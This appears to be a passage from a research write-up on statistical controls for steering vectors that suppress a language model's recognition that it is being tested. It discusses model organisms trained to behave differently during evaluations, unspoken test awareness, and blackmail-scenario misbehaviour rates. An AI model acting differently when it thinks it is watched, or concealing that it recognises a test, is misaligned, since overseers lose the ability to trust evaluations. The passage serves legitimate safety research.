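With ten controls, p can't be lower than 1/11, about 0.09, even if the target has a larger effect than all of them. By this test, the ten random features used with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too few to show at the 5% level that any one vector had a larger effect than random features. Running more prompts wouldn't help, because each control vector counts as one observation.

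The controls also need the same dose as the target. Experimenters usually match them by length. Luo and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Becker, instead match how far each vector shifts the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. They measure this shift by the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change. For a small push of size c along a direction v, it is approximately

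½ · c² · vᵀFv

where F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times as large for one vector as for another, the first needs only a tenth of the length to have the same dose. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the random features matched the length of the chosen features but not that of the four vectors from prompt pairs, and nothing was matched by its effect on neutral text.

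Luo and colleagues tried their method on a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. The vector raised the model's score, a difference in logits, by 4.23. They compared it with three kinds of control vector, 320 of each, at the same dose: random directions, random directions within the eight main components of the model's activations, and vectors rebuilt from the target vector's prompt pairs after randomly swapping the two prompts in some pairs.

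| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the target | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the target | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% | 0.009 |
| Main components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% | 0.009 |
| Swapped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% | 0.016 |

Even the random directions had 26.5% of the target's effect on average, so an effect from an unrelated vector isn't surprising in itself. The target failed only the comparison with swapped pairs, where Luo and colleagues required p below 0.01. But the four controls that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the target, so they were nearly copies of it, and the failed comparison is only weak evidence that the target's effect isn't specific.

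Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each control's cosine similarity with the target, which would be a useful check on the bookshelf vector. In their experiment, vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the target's effect on average, so even a control that overlaps only modestly with the target can produce most of its effect. These figures come from one layer of one model and may not apply to GLM-5.

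The full test also includes the prompts where steering works least well. As a positive control, a vector for switching from English to French passed it in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which shows that a vector can pass. A vector that fails may still have a specific effect that the test was too weak to detect.

Another of their experiments suggests a further control. They asked two models about 64 facts, with a user who was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and scored the answers in two ways. On both scores, steering made both models less likely to side with a user who was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and score, it also made them less likely to side with a user who was right, so the vector seemed to make them disagree with users in general.

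A vector meant to suppress test recognition could also make a model more compliant or careless in general. Experimenters could check this by applying the vector to prompts that the model already treats as real. If bad behaviour increases there too, at least part of the vector's effect does not come from suppressing recognition.

### When there is little recognition left to measure

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) show in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* how a floor effect can make it impossible to tell whether steering suppressed a model's recognition that it is being tested. They had a judge model score answers from 0, for no sign of test awareness, to 3, for changing strategy because of it. In all six models they tested, at least 93.9% of unsteered answers scored 0, so steering could lower few of the scores.

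Steering four of these models towards test recognition raised the average score, by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B. Steering away from it did not consistently lower the score, but the distribution of unsteered scores implies averages of only about 0.04 to 0.06 for these models, so there was almost no room for a decrease. This null result therefore doesn't show that the vector failed to suppress recognition.

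The same problem can affect tests of serious misconduct. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never mention being tested in these scenarios. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, but brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%.

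Counting bad actions can also miss large changes when the starting rate is very low. If steering raised the chance of blackmail a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, we would still expect only 0.1 cases in 100 prompts. Measuring the log-probability of the first words of a harmful action could reveal such a change. Measuring log-probability also helped Huang rank attention heads when accuracy was stuck at zero.

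### Models trained to behave differently in tests

A good positive control is a model whose behaviour is known to depend on recognising a test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model write code in evaluations as if it were deployed. This shows that steering can suppress behaviour that depends on recognising a test, at least in a model trained to behave that way.

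In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then compared steering the model with telling it about its situation. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told "not an evaluation" | Told it is deployed | Steered towards deployment |
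|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 98.3% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 0.5% | 97.9% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 0.9% | 61.0% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0.9% |

With the same vector and dose, steering almost eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon but had little effect on MMLU, where the questions look most like a test. Success on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that steering suppresses recognition on another, so developers need to check the effect on the test they want to interpret.

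Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation worked much better than steering. However, the model had learned a rule about when to write the symbol, so it may have followed the prompt's wording without changing its internal assessment of whether it was being tested. Telling it that it was deployed had little effect. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be in an evaluation.

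A model that is told it is deployed may not believe it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told several models that they were deployed, then asked whether they were being evaluated. The models said yes 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the style of the prompt. So if such a prompt doesn't change the rate of bad behaviour, the reason may be only that the model didn't believe it.

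The symbol is also a poor positive control for blackmail tests, because it appeared in only 0.2% of answers to blackmail scenarios, and in 0.4% when the prompt explicitly stated that this was an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues attribute these low rates to the difference between these scenarios and the model's training data. Suppressing the symbol elsewhere doesn't show that the same steering would work in a blackmail scenario.

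They also tested whether activation oracles could predict the symbol before it appeared. The best setup had a median AUC of only 0.632 over four sets of prompts. The oracle and the model both differed from Anthropic's, but the result is a reason not to rely on an oracle alone to check whether steering has suppressed recognition.

A direction can work for steering but fail as a readout. The direction Donnelly and colleagues used for steering had a median AUC of 0.485 for predicting the symbol, no better than chance. They also tried a direction from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and it did little better.

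### What an unchanged rate supports

How much an unchanged rate shows depends on how often the model still recognises the test after steering. Let a be the share of runs in which it does, and m the rate at which it would misbehave without recognising the test. Suppose that recognition always prevents misbehaviour, that steering has no other effect, and that m is the same in all runs. Then

observed rate = (1 − a) · m

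If none of n independent runs shows misbehaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about

m ≤ 3 / (n · (1 − a))

If a behaviour appears in none of 100 runs and the model no longer recognises the test in any of them, the upper bound on the behaviour's rate is 3%. If the model still recognises the test half the time, the bound is 6%, and at 90% it is 30%. A result of zero in 100 can therefore be quite informative or almost useless, depending on how often the model still recognises the test, which developers can't yet measure well.

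A stronger experiment would use a positive control in the same scenario. Developers could train a copy of the model to blackmail people only when it doesn't recognise a test, then steer both models in the same way. If the copy then blackmailed people and the original didn't, ineffective steering would be a much less likely explanation for the original's null result. That explanation would still be possible, because training might create a link between recognition and behaviour that is easier to break than one that arose naturally.

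If steering passes these checks and the rate stays near zero, this is evidence that test recognition isn't what prevents frequent misbehaviour in these scenarios. The model might still behave badly in other situations, or at a rate too low for the experiment to detect. The result also applies only to the model tested, so developers need to repeat the experiment for each new model. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, in different models.
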